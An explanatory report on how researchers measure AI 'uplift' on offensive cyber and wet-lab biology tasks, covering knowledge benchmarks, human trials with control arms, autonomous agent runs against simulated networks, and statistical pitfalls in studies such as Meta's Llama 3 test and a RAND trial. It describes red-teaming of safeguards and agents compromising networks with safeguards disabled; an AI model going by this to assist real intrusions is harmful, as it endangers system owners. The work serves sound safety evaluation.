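# Human-AI team trials of hands-on uplift in offensive cyber and biology laboratory tasks

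## Knowledge tests, hands-on trials and autonomous runs

Hands-on uplift trials are experiments that measure how much an AI model helps people with a potentially harmful task. Researchers set all participants the same work, give only some of them the model, and compare how far the two groups get. The work is either breaking into a test computer system or carrying out a procedure in a wet lab, where people handle physical biological or chemical materials. "Uplift" is the change in what a person achieves on a task because they have AI, measured against a stated comparison. Because the change can be zero or negative, *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls the usual name for this research, "human uplift studies", a misnomer.

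Most AI testing examines the model by itself. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its early statement of methods, *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), lists question sets, red-teaming, human uplift evaluations and evaluations of agents. In red-teaming, experts probe what a model can do and try to break the safeguards (refusals, filters and classifiers) that stop it from helping with dangerous requests. An agent is an AI that runs commands and uses tools itself over many steps, whereas a chatbot gives advice in text that a person has to carry out.

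The methods are easier to compare on a single harmless task. Suppose an instructor sets up a capture-the-flag (CTF) exercise by leaving a weakness in a practice server on a closed network and hiding a short string of text where only a successful intruder can read it. Participants prove the breach by handing in the string. To assess how a new AI model affects the server's security, an evaluator can quiz the model, have people use it to write plans, have people use it to attempt the breach, or let an agent attempt the breach alone.

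### Questions put to the model

The quiz is the quickest method. The evaluator writes questions about the kind of software the server runs, what an error message means or what a setting is likely to do, and a program marks the answers. AISI says it uses automated benchmarks to ask a model hundreds of questions and get a quick reading of its capabilities. Evaluators can also track progress by giving each new model the same questions. In its 2024 statement, AISI reported that accuracy on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5% to 60% across models from 2021 to 2023.

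A high score on a knowledge test shows that a model has relevant knowledge and can produce it when asked the right question. The test involves no hands-on work, such as attacking a server, and the examiner has already worked out what to ask, which beginners find hard. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) makes both points about biology benchmarks. These tests do not measure whether anyone could carry out a laboratory procedure, or whether a novice could get expert-level answers from a model capable of giving them or apply those answers during a long, complicated task.

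### A written plan

An evaluator can have people plan a breach without letting them attempt it. Half the participants consult the model, the other half use the internet, and everyone writes down how they would break into the server. Specialists then grade the plans, ideally without knowing who had which help. This kind of study captures some of what a knowledge test misses, because participants must decide what to ask and which answers to believe. It is also safe, which matters more in biology than on a practice server. Hong and colleagues note that the published studies of people using AI in biology have mostly dealt with planning and information retrieval on paper.

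A plan leaves out the errors that people make while working. The server may run a different version of the software from the one in the plan. A command may return nothing, and a beginner cannot tell whether the step failed or succeeded. A plan's grade can also understate what a participant could do, because they might have fixed a gap in the plan within minutes once the server rejected the attempt and a chatbot explained the error message.

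Feedback on mistakes comes more slowly in a wet lab. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave volunteers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States a harmless three-day procedure with bacteria. The first two days generally ended with an overnight incubation, after which bacterial growth indicated whether the work had succeeded. The paper distinguishes "real uplift", a rise in what a person can competently do, from uplift in knowledge. It describes a large gap between designing something with an AI's help and carrying out the design, especially for people without relevant expertise. Part of the gap is tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and find hard to pass on in words. Even a correct protocol does not supply skills such as steady hands or the ability to notice when a culture looks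 wrong.

### The task done by a person with AI

In a hands-on trial, participants try to break into the practice server. The person who carries out the task, with or without AI, is called the operator. An operator using a chatbot types each command, reads the result, decides what to report back and chooses what to try next. An agent does much of this work itself, so the operator's role is closer to supervision.

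If 40 of 100 operators with a chatbot capture the flag, that count does not show how much the chatbot helped, because some of them might have succeeded without it. Researchers therefore run a control arm, a group that works without the AI under test and usually has ordinary internet access. AISI's 2024 statement proposed comparing AI with "existing tools such as internet search" to measure a model's counterfactual impact, meaning what a bad actor could do with it beyond what he could do already. The statement suggests that a chatbot could help more than a search engine because it can coach a user and troubleshoot a specific fault, but adds that models were often wrong and might leave a novice worse off.

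Keeping the control arm free of AI takes some effort because so many people now use it daily. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, both arms could use search engines, Wikipedia and YouTube, and one arm could also use language models. For the control arm, the researchers blocked language models on the laptops and the network. They also blocked email and messaging services, through which participants might have found outside help, and made discussion forums read-only.

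A randomised controlled trial (RCT) assigns participants to arms by chance. If volunteers could choose, the confident programmers might all pick the chatbot, and their success would look like an effect of the chatbot. Random assignment spreads skill, patience and motivation across the arms, along with traits that nobody thought to measure, so researchers can credit a remaining difference to the AI. Randomisation balances the arms only on average, so it needs many participants. The Los Alamos study had five people in each arm, so one skilled participant could shift an arm's success rate by 20 percentage points. Problems can also arise after assignment. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a framework for designing and judging such studies, lists control participants who secretly use AI and models that change during the trial. When the AI helps,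 secret use in the control arm makes the help look smaller than it was.

Trials also differ in how skilled their participants are. A novice has little or no training in the task, while an expert does such work routinely. Many people fall between the two, and each trial sets its own cut-off. Hong and colleagues recruited people with minimal laboratory experience, which allowed biology students to take part; Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited laboratory employees who had never done wet-lab work. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that AISI commissioned from the research institute RAND. Its 157 participants fell into skill tiers that included novices and people with a technical background. They attempted attack chains, sequences of steps that must all succeed for an intrusion to reach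 its goal. A computer science student may be a novice at intrusion and still know a good deal that a shop assistant does not, so results for "novices" should be reported with the trial's definition of the term.

A well-run trial of this kind supports a causal claim about how much further a particular group of people got on a particular task with a particular model than they would have without it. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends treating a single study as evidence only about the combination of people, model and task it tested. Unlike a real attacker, a volunteer on a practice server has permission to be there and no need to hide, and the model he used may be out of date by the time the results appear.

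### The task done by an agent alone

In an autonomous run, the evaluator connects an agent to a network, tells it to find a hidden string and leaves it to work. The evaluator doesn't need to recruit participants and can repeat the attempt as often as the budget allows. AISI has tracked the cyber abilities of models since 2023, first with chat sessions, then with CTFs and later with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker must chain many steps together. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, explains that ranges were added because even an expert-level CTF tests particular skills in isolation, while a real attack takes dozens of steps across several machines. One of AISI's ranges has 32 steps, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours.

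Runs of this kind now provide strong evidence of what a model can do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models compromised a simulated network without human help in every completed run. The network had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. These models would almost certainly compromise the practice server, which has a single planted weakness.

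Autonomous runs leave out the human operator, who has several jobs in a real intrusion. Someone has to choose the target, instruct the agent and supply access. In the April evaluation, AISI explicitly directed the model to attack and gave it a network connection, and in December it tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, an option ordinary customers don't have. An operator may also have to help an agent that is stuck. On Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial control systems, Claude Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, and AISI drew no conclusion about its skill with the industrial equipment behind it. An operator with a little experience might have got the model past that point, but a test without an operator cannot show whether this is so. In biology the omission is more basic, because a model that runs commands on a computer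 cannot do the physical work at the bench.

A model can succeed at a task alone without enabling a particular person to do it, or enable that person despite usually failing alone. An agent that captures the flag in every run doesn't help a novice if it refuses his requests or he never gets it connected to the target. A professional tester who could have captured the flag alone may only save time by using the same agent. A weaker model that fails nine runs in ten, always at the same step, may enable a student to finish if he can do that step himself.

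### Who wants the answer

When AI developers decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards, they need to know whom it enables to complete dangerous tasks they would otherwise fail. Refusals that keep novices from a dangerous ability also hinder students and security staff, and developers can weigh this trade-off better if they know who gains that ability from the model. Several large developers have published frameworks that tie such decisions to risk thresholds. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the Act, lists human uplift studies as a suitable method, but developers may instead choose question sets, task-based evaluations or red-teaming. Developers who sign the code commit to withholding or restricting a model, or adding safeguards,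 if they find its risks unacceptable.

CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code requires signatories to assess cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats in every case. Signatories must also set their limits beforehand so that they cannot change them when a release is near. However, the developers choose those limits themselves and need to publish little of what they find. According to Paskov and colleagues, laws in New York and California require public reporting of safety evaluations. Of the 16 uplift studies that their interviewees discussed, three were not expected to be published, for reasons of security or commercial confidentiality.

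Governments want to know how the danger is spread among possible attackers. Aguirre and colleagues say they ran their trial because there was little evidence on how much AI helps people less skilled than expert hackers. Defenders have a more immediate interest. Martin (2026) reported on 24 November, in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had observed this rise since September. The attackers were using agent software originally made for security testing. The agency said they exploited only known weaknesses, but AI had made the attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. A company deciding which known weaknesses to patch first would like to know which ones still take a skilled intruder to exploit.

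### Which studies count

From here on, this report counts a study as evidence of hands-on uplift if people carried out the task itself, on a computer system or at a laboratory bench, and the study compares them with people who did the task without the AI under test. Few published studies meet both conditions. Random assignment makes the comparison more trustworthy, but neither it nor a large sample is required, so the Los Alamos study of ten volunteers qualifies.

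Some studies that fall short are still informative and count as near misses. AISI's early project with the security company Trail of Bits broke a cyberattack into discrete tasks and scored language models against experts on each one. Its conclusions about help for novices relied on specialists' judgement, and it had no group of people working unaided. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares novices using AI with novices without it, experts, and models working alone, but its tasks are done on a computer rather than at the lab bench.

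## How uplift is defined and calculated

Organisations define uplift differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, RAND uses the term for any gain in human performance from access to AI, while AISI uses it for gains on harmful tasks that a bad actor might carry out. OpenAI has used it for differences in performance between versions of a model, with no people in the comparison. Even researchers who share a definition can get very different figures from the same trial, depending on how they express the change and whom they compare.

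### Points, ratios and odds

Suppose that 2% of the control arm break into a well-defended practice server, and 8% of the people with AI do. The difference is 6 percentage points, and the ratio is 4. On an easier server the rates are 40% and 58%, a difference of 18 points and a ratio of 1.45. AI therefore helped three times as much on the easier server if uplift is measured in points, but far more on the harder one if it is measured as a ratio.

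The difference measures extra successes. If 1,000 people like the participants attacked each server, AI would add 60 break-ins on the hard one and 180 on the easy one. A government preparing for more intrusions needs this kind of figure and a rough idea of how many people will try. The ratio is useful for scaling up an existing estimate of how often such attacks succeed. The same ratio cannot apply to every task, because quadrupling a 40% success rate would give 160%.

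Ratios are also unstable when few people succeed. With 100 people in each arm, one more success in the control arm of the first example would cut the ratio from 4 to 2.7, but the difference only from 6 points to 5. If nobody in the control arm succeeds, the ratio is undefined.

Statisticians often report an odds ratio instead. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 40% success rate means odds of 0.67 and a 58% rate means odds of 1.38, which gives an odds ratio of 2.1. For the rise from 2% to 8%, the odds ratio is 4.3. The odds ratio is close to the plain ratio when success is rare, but the gap grows as success becomes more common. Anyone who reads 2.1 as "twice as likely to succeed" will therefore overstate the result on the easier server. Readers can calculate all three measures if a trial report gives both success rates.

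### Time saved

When nearly everyone can finish a task, success rates hardly differ, so researchers measure time instead. Averaging only the finishers' times is misleading when AI changes who finishes. In a hypothetical trial with 100 operators in each arm and a ten-hour limit, 20 people finish without AI, in five hours on average. With AI, 20 equally skilled people finish in an average of four hours, and another 20, who would have failed without it, finish in an average of eight. The average among finishers with AI is six hours, so AI appears to slow people down by an hour, even though it made the stronger operators an hour faster and enabled some weaker ones to finish.

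A tool that slows people down can appear to speed them up for the same reason. Suppose that without the tool, half of the finishers take five hours and half take nine and a half, an average of 7.25 hours. A tool that adds an hour to everyone's time pushes the slower half past the time limit, so only the faster half is counted and the average falls to six hours. Random assignment does not prevent this, because it balances the groups only at the start, and the tool then changes who finishes.

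Researchers can avoid the bias by including everyone in the calculation, for example by counting each non-finisher as having taken the full ten hours. In the first example, this gives an average of 9 hours without AI and 8.4 with it. Hong and colleagues used a related method, the restricted mean survival time, and found that participants with AI succeeded at growing human cells about six days earlier. That figure reflects both more people succeeding and people succeeding sooner, so it is not the time a typical finisher saved.

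Outside a trial, people also change what they work on. In *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, distinguishes between uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value. For example, a security tester might spend seven hours a day examining servers and one hour writing scripts. If AI makes only the scripts faster, by ten times, the same work takes 7.1 hours instead of eight, a speed-up of 1.13 times. If he then spends half his day on scripts, the new day's work would have taken him 44 hours without AI, a speed-up of 5.5 times. The gain in value lies between the two, because he would not have thought most of those scripts worth writing by hand. A METR survey of technical workers (2026) therefore asked about value and speed separately. A trial with set tasks measures the gain on work its designers chose, but an attacker with AI may choose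 other work.

### The person, the AI and the two together

A full design measures the success rates of people alone, people with AI, and AI alone on the same task. The rate for people with AI minus the rate for people alone is the gain to the person, which is what most trials mean by uplift. The rate for people with AI minus the rate for AI alone is the gain or loss from keeping the person. *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the person and the AI together a "cyborg" and the second difference the "cyborg gap".

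The invented rates below show why a trial that leaves out the AI working alone can mislead.

| Case | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Gain to the person | Gain from keeping the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with a helpful chatbot | 10% | 30% | 50% | +40 points | +20 points |
| Novice with a strong agent | 10% | 70% | 50% | +40 points | −20 points |
| Expert with a weak model | 60% | 30% | 55% | −5 points | +25 points |

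Both novices gain 40 points, so a trial with only two arms could not distinguish their cases. The novice with the agent would do better to let it work alone. An assessment of the agent's danger should consider the 70% it scores alone as well as the 50% it scores with the novice, because attackers can learn not to interfere. The expert does slightly worse with the weak model because he follows its poor advice, though the model does much worse without him.

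These comparisons are fair only if the model, task, time limit and number of attempts match. If an agent succeeds in 30% of attempts and the attempts are independent, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, which should not be compared with a team's single attempt. The evaluators who prepare the autonomous run also usually know how to instruct an agent, whereas a novice has to work this out during the trial. If the agent does better alone than with the novice, part of the difference may therefore be due to the evaluators' skill.

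Model versions are hard to match because models change quickly. Anthropic had teams of people do a set of robot-dog tasks with and without its model Claude, and later had a newer version, Opus 4.7, attempt each task alone three times. This covers all three conditions, but any gap between the teams and the model working alone also reflects the newer version. *Cyborg evals*, another forum post, suggests tracking the AI's performance as a share of the team's over time, where 100% means the person adds nothing on average.

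### Choosing the control arm

Suppose 5% of participants capture a flag with only the software's manual, 15% with the internet, 25% with the internet and last year's model, and 30% with the internet and a new model. The new model's uplift is 25, 15 or 5 percentage points, depending on the control arm. The manual-only comparison includes help that a search engine would also have given. The internet comparison shows what the new model adds to other public resources, and the older-model comparison shows what it adds for people who already have its predecessor.

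A developer about to release a model may care most about the last figure, but relying on it alone is risky. Five successive gains of 5 points add up to 25, even though no single comparison would have looked alarming.

Internet-only control arms are becoming harder to keep free of AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines now include AI and that much online text is AI-generated. Control participants can also use commercial models at home after a session. If the true success rates are 20% without AI and 40% with it, and a fifth of the control arm secretly use AI and get its full benefit, that arm will score 24% and the measured gain will shrink from 20 percentage points to 16. In an exit survey by Hong and colleagues, four of the 76 control participants admitted occasional AI use, and excluding them did not change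 the study's conclusions.

Some people will not join a trial that might deny them AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more and more software developers declined to join METR's experiments for this reason, and that this probably made the measured speed-up too small. Those who declined were likely to be the ones who expected most from the tools. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have put others off. Some developers also told METR that they attempted different kinds of task when they had AI agents.

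One alternative is to compare how long people take with AI now with times recorded before such tools existed. The LessWrong post on uplift studies lists two drawbacks: the recorded tasks are going out of date, and current models can do many of them without a person. The post also proposes comparing people who use one generation of a model with people who use the next. Nobody has to give up AI in such a trial, which should make recruitment easier.

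### A trial against an older model

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) reports a pilot of this design. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active human time for the same task, which was to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training an existing AI model). The task did not involve hacking, but the same design would suit an intrusion task.

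METR found that people with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours of active work to match the performance that people with Opus 4.6 had reached after eight hours. Dividing 8 by 4.4 gives METR's estimate of a 1.8-fold speed-up.

The outcome in this method is a running time rather than a pass or fail, so every participant has a score at every hour and researchers don't have to discard people who never "finish". The fixed task also stops participants from switching to work that suits their model. But the speed-up depends on the performance target METR chose, and a different target, such as the older model's two-hour result, might have given a different figure. The speed-up also counts only human effort, leaving out the time the agent worked unattended and the cost of computing.

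The pilot does not show how much either model helps compared with no AI. If an earlier trial had found that Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as they were unaided, multiplying the two results would give 2.7 for Fable 5, but that figure would be valid only if both trials used similar people, the same task and the same target. The LessWrong post also objects to comparing successive models because developers train each new model on the sort of work engineers do today, so such tasks may make it look better than it is. The objection is relevant here because AI developers themselves work on making training scripts faster. METR presents the pilot as a test of the method, in a series of notes that get less review than its full research posts.

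### How many people a trial needs

Statistical power is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If an AI helps by that amount, a trial with 90% power would give a statistically significant result in about 90 of 100 repeats with new volunteers. Larger samples and larger effects raise power, but researchers have to choose the sample size before they know the effect size.

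The sample size in the trial by Hong and colleagues depended on assumed success rates. Active Site, the research non-profit that ran the trial, chose success at all three core laboratory tasks as the main outcome. For the control arm, the researchers assumed success rates of 53%, 58.5% and 42% on the individual tasks. Multiplying these gives 13%, but they also assumed that people who succeeded at the first task would tend to succeed at the third, which raised the figure to 18.8%. The corresponding figure for the AI arm was 40.4%. Detecting a difference of that size with 90% power required about 75 people per arm, and the trial enrolled 153 in total.

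Subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records) were more cautious. In a survey, they predicted rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Detecting that 15-point gap would have required nearly 120 people per arm, by the same kind of calculation.

Even the forecasters were far too optimistic. Five of the 76 people in the control arm (6.6%) completed all three tasks, as did four of the 77 with AI (5.2%). With so few successes, Hong and colleagues estimate the trial's power at about 36% for an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. An odds ratio of 2 would have meant a success rate of about 12% in the AI arm, almost double the control rate, and the trial had nearly a two-in-three chance of missing an effect of that size. As Active Site points out, one or two lucky participants can change a result like this. Two more successes in the AI arm would have given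 it the higher success rate.

The difference between the arms was not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could easily have produced it, but this does not show that AI had no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates, which is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The range also includes the 2.1-fold increase in the researchers' plan.

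The same counts are more informative in percentage points. A standard calculation gives a range of roughly −10 to +7 points for the difference, which excludes the 22-point gain assumed in planning the trial. The trial is good evidence against a large absolute gain on these tasks in eight weeks, but it provides little evidence about whether AI doubled a small chance of success.

*Principles and Guidelines* advises researchers to report an effect's size and interval, not just whether it is significant. It also recommends a stricter significance threshold for new causal claims, 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. For the gap Active Site planned to detect, a two-sided test at that threshold would need almost 150 people per arm, about twice as many. Adding arms makes that number harder to reach. In a post on lessons from the biology trial, METR (2026) notes that adding another model is straightforward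 once researchers have recruited participants, but splitting 150 people across three arms leaves only 50 in each.

### Partial progress and pooled estimates

A pass-or-fail outcome does not distinguish a participant who stopped at the last step from one who never began. Hong and colleagues therefore broke four of the tasks into steps and recorded how far each participant got. The AI arm was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps. For each task, they then estimated the probability that having AI raised the odds of reaching a later step. The estimates ranged from 81% to 96%.

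Such scores use data from everyone who made some progress. They are weaker evidence than 21 wins out of 22 might suggest, because anyone who reaches the fifth step has passed the first four, so an early lead carries forward. The statistical model also assumes that AI changes the odds by the same factor at every step of a task, which is doubtful if AI mainly helps people get started. In the DNA-assembly task, the AI arm led at every step except the last, where it fell behind. AI can likewise help more people reach the last step of an attack chain without helping them complete it.

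Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks to get more information than each gives alone. They fitted a Bayesian model, which starts from a broad range of plausible effects and narrows it using the data. The model was hierarchical, meaning that it treated the effects on the five tasks as different but related, so results on one task influenced the estimates for the others. It also allowed for differences in skill between participants. For a "typical" task of this kind, they estimated that AI multiplied success by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI improved success at all was 85.5%.

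For the three core tasks together, the statistical model estimated a ratio of 1.32, although the raw ratio was 0.79. The estimate rose above 1 because the AI arm had done better on most of the separate tasks. This adjustment is reasonable if AI's effect on pipetting or growing cells helps predict its effect on producing a virus, but much less so if AI is good at explaining routine procedures and bad at choosing DNA fragments. The researchers also added this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded. When they tried other statistical models, the pooled estimates stayed broadly similar but the estimates for individual tasks did not. The figure of 1.42 is therefore better evidence about the average task than about any particular task.

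## Starting and finishing an intrusion with a chatbot's help

An operator breaking into a computer system must first work out what the target is running, which tools to use and what their output means. Later, the operator must exploit a particular weakness and turn limited access into control of the machine. A chatbot might explain the early steps well but be of little use in the later ones. Onboarding uplift is the gain from help with getting started, and execution uplift is the gain from help with the hard steps that follow.

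*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) describes in detail the onboarding of one of its two co-authors, a computer science undergraduate who had worked with computer systems for about six years but had never tried a CTF. Over almost a year, she attempted CTF challenges with an open-source framework in which language models operate ordinary security-testing tools. In her written reflections, she credits the AI with giving her an overview, structure and guidance, which made her first encounters less taxing. The case illustrates what onboarding can involve, but AI's contribution cannot be measured from it because there was only one participant and no control arm, and the framework did some of the work that a chatbot would have left to her. For comparison, the study used the self-reported results of 29 people who had tried the same national competition challenges,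 most of whom had some experience of working with AI.

### The arithmetic of an attack chain

In a hypothetical chain of three steps, half of all operators pass the first step, half of those pass the second, and 5% of those who reach the third pass it. So 1.25% of operators finish (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.0125). If a chatbot raises the pass rate on the first step from 50% to 90%, the share who finish rises only to 2.25%. The table shows how 10,000 operators would progress through this chain with different kinds of help.

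| Help from the chatbot | Pass the first step | Pass the second step | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 2,500 | 125 |
| First-step pass rate rises from 50% to 90% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 225 |
| Third-step pass rate rises from 5% to 25% | 5,000 | 2,500 | 625 |
| Odds of passing double at every step | 6,667 | 4,444 | 423 |

The better start gets 4,000 more people past the first step but adds only 100 finishers. Raising the third pass rate from 5% to 9% would add just as many, since that is also a 1.8-fold improvement. The third step also has more room for improvement. Even if everyone passed the first step, only 2.5% would finish, whereas the pass rate on the third could still rise twentyfold. Aguirre and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers focus on measuring such bottlenecks, where a little more help could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

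Even the estimate of 225 finishers may be too high, because it assumes that the 4,000 people who needed help with the first step are as good at the remaining steps as the 5,000 who didn't. They are probably weaker. If they pass each later step at half the usual rate, they add 25 finishers instead of 100.

In a trial with a fixed time limit, an operator who finishes the first step in one hour instead of four has three more hours for the difficult part. If the third step mainly takes patience, onboarding uplift can therefore lead to more successes at the end, even if the chatbot gives no further help.

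Outside a trial, people must first decide to attempt an intrusion. If AI doubled the number of people who tried, and the newcomers succeeded as often as everyone else, the number of successful intrusions would double even though nobody's chance of success had changed. Hands-on trials don't measure this effect because everyone in them has already agreed to make an attempt.

### Meta's study of Llama 3

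In 2024 Meta tested whether its model Llama 3 405B helped people hack (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024, *CYBERSECEVAL 3*). The model is far behind current ones, so its scores are mainly of historical interest, but the test's design had a flaw that can also mislead readers of newer studies.

Sixty-two Meta employees volunteered for the study. Half were experts in offensive security. The other half, whom the researchers called novices, had technical backgrounds but were not security experts. Everyone spent an hour on a challenge from Hack The Box, a hacking simulation service, with a search engine and no language model. They then spent an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty, with Llama available as a chatbot. The researchers recorded how many phases of the attack each person completed and how long each phase took. The phases were mapping the network, identifying a vulnerability,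 exploiting it, and gaining higher privileges on the machine.

Novices completed 22% more phases in the hour with Llama and took about 9 minutes and 12 seconds less per phase. Experts completed 6% fewer phases, and their average time per phase changed by less than two minutes. None of these differences was statistically significant. No novice completed every phase in either hour.

Wan and colleagues conclude that any benefit to novices was "marginal and inconsistent". Meta's main paper on the model, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), reports "insignificant uplift" for both groups. But the study was too small to establish that the benefit was marginal. Wan and colleagues note that performance varied so much that the study could detect only large effects. For example, if the 31 novices completed an average of 1.5 phases each in the first hour, a 22% increase would be a third of a phase. If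 the change from one hour to the next varied between people with a standard deviation of one phase, the 95% confidence interval for the average gain would run from just below zero to 0.7 phases, which would be a substantial gain in a four-phase attack.

Some details of the study suggest that the model helped more at the start than at the hard steps. Novices said that it reduced their mental effort and that they felt they were learning faster. One participant with more experience found it good at weighing possible next steps but poor at identifying specific exploits to try. Llama models showed a similar pattern when they worked alone in 85 runs against a Windows server. They identified network services and open ports efficiently, but every attempt to exploit a weakness failed. A chatbot that cannot do the hard step itself may still help a person with it, but it can offer less help there than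 with the earlier steps.

### Why the order of the two hours matters

Everyone in Meta's study worked the first hour without the model and the second with it. Participants had an hour's practice before they got the model, so the study could not separate the model's effect from that of practice. Wan and colleagues list this as a possible confounding factor.

Suppose AI adds 0.2 phases to a person's score, practice adds 0.3, and a slightly harder second challenge takes away 0.1. Participants would complete 0.4 more phases in the second hour, and anyone who credited the whole gain to AI would report twice its real effect.

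The order may also explain why novices appeared to gain and experts did not. Novices learn more than experts from an hour's practice, so they could have improved more even if the model had helped neither group.

Other features of the second hour could have hidden a real benefit. Some participants were under time pressure because their sessions overran into scheduled meetings. Some were reluctant to interrupt the model's long answers because they wanted to give the observers complete output. These problems would have lowered scores with Llama, while practice would have raised them, and the study offers no way to tell which effect was larger.

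Researchers can separate the effect of AI from the effect of practice with a crossover design, in which half the participants use AI first and the other half use it second. In the example, people who use AI first lose 0.2 phases in the second hour because they no longer have AI, gain 0.3 from practice and lose 0.1 to the harder challenge, so their score stays the same. People who use AI second gain 0.2 from AI instead of losing it, so their score rises by 0.4. Half the difference between the two changes is 0.2, which is the true effect of AI.

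A crossover trial works only if the chatbot's benefit ends when the chatbot is taken away. A participant who has learned from it how to map a network will still know how in the next hour, and if he does well without AI, the AI will look less useful. Since onboarding consists partly of such learning, a crossover would tend to underestimate how much the chatbot helps with it. Separate arms avoid this problem but require more participants, because nobody serves as his own comparison.

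### The RAND trial

In a trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, Aguirre and colleagues gave 157 people challenges in network operations, operating-system exploitation, and the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. The trial ran between September 2025 and January 2026, with half of the participants randomly assigned to have access to AI and half to work without it. The models tested were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The trial therefore measured the effect of access to models of different ages, rather than to the best one.

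*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, the follow-up by Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), adds that participants used the models as chatbots and had eight hours to work on the challenges. It describes the more skilled participants as fairly advanced technical users, some with a background in cybersecurity. Meta counted software engineers with no security experience as novices, whereas RAND would probably have placed them in its technical tier.

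The main outcome was whether people could complete three attack chains from beginning to end. The differences between the arms were mostly not statistically significant in any skill tier. On the harder chains, nearly everyone failed with or without AI. The differences were larger on the easiest chain, where AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants.

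The clearest result is that few people with AI finished the harder chains, and this result hardly depends on how well the control arm did. Eight hours with a leading chatbot of 2025 was not enough for most of these participants to complete a difficult intrusion, even on systems that nobody was defending. Refusals may have contributed, since the chatbot refused at least one request from half of the people with AI.

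The 18-point difference is much less certain. RAND's summary gives no confidence interval or number of people in each tier, but the size of the trial limits how precise the estimate can be. If half of the participants were novices, each arm had about 40 of them. With hypothetical completion rates of 20% without AI and 38% with it, the 95% interval for the difference would run from roughly −2 to +38 points, so the true effect could be zero or twice the measured one.

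Comparing uplift between the two tiers is harder still. With 40 people in each of the four groups, and completion rates of 90% and 95% for the technical participants, the interval for their 5-point gain would be about −7 to +17. The gap between the two tiers' gains is 13 points, with an interval of roughly −10 to +36. At these rates, a trial would need about 1,300 people to have a 90% chance of detecting a true gap of that size. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends that researchers choose such subgroup comparisons in advance and calculate statistical power for them separately. Aguirre and colleagues appropriately describe the evidence for greater uplift among novices as limited.

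They suggest that the gap may reflect "skill-levelling", a pattern seen in other studies where AI helps weaker performers more. A ceiling effect could produce the same gap. If 90% of technical participants can complete the easiest chain without AI, AI cannot raise their success rate by more than 10 points. With the invented rates above, AI multiplies the odds of success by about 2.5 for novices and 2.1 for technical participants. The difference between the novices' 18-point gain and the technical participants' 5-point gain would then come mostly from how easy the chain already was for the technical participants.

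Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. At those rates, a task that takes six hours without AI would take novices about 2 hours 45 minutes and technical participants about 4 hours 15 minutes. Neither speed-up was statistically significant. Because the comparisons exclude people who didn't finish, the true speed-ups could be larger or smaller if AI changed who finished.

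### Whether the early gain was onboarding

Within the chains, novices gained most from AI on the first questions. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as onboarding uplift, meaning that AI gave participants some combination of basic skills and motivation to carry on, rather than simply improving their performance on every task. This is plausible, but several other explanations fit the same pattern.

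One is the arithmetic of the chain. In the last row of the table above, the chatbot doubles the odds of passing at every step, so it helps equally throughout. The gain is 17 percentage points after the first step, 19 after the second and only 3 at the end, but as a ratio it grows from 1.3 to 1.8 to 3.4. An AI that helped equally at every step could therefore appear to help most near the start or most at the end, depending on whether the gain is measured in percentage points or as a ratio.

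Researchers could instead calculate the pass rate for each question among the people who reached it. This removes the arithmetic effect but introduces a bias. Suppose that 50 of 100 novices pass the first question without AI and 90 of 100 pass with it, and that AI makes no difference to the second question. The 50 stronger novices pass the second question 80% of the time, and the 40 who needed help with the first pass it 30% of the time. The pass rate on the second question is then 80% in the control arm and 58% in the AI arm. AI appears to make people worse at the second question only because it helped weaker novices reach it. The same bias could hide a real benefit on later questions, so that AI appears to help only with getting started.

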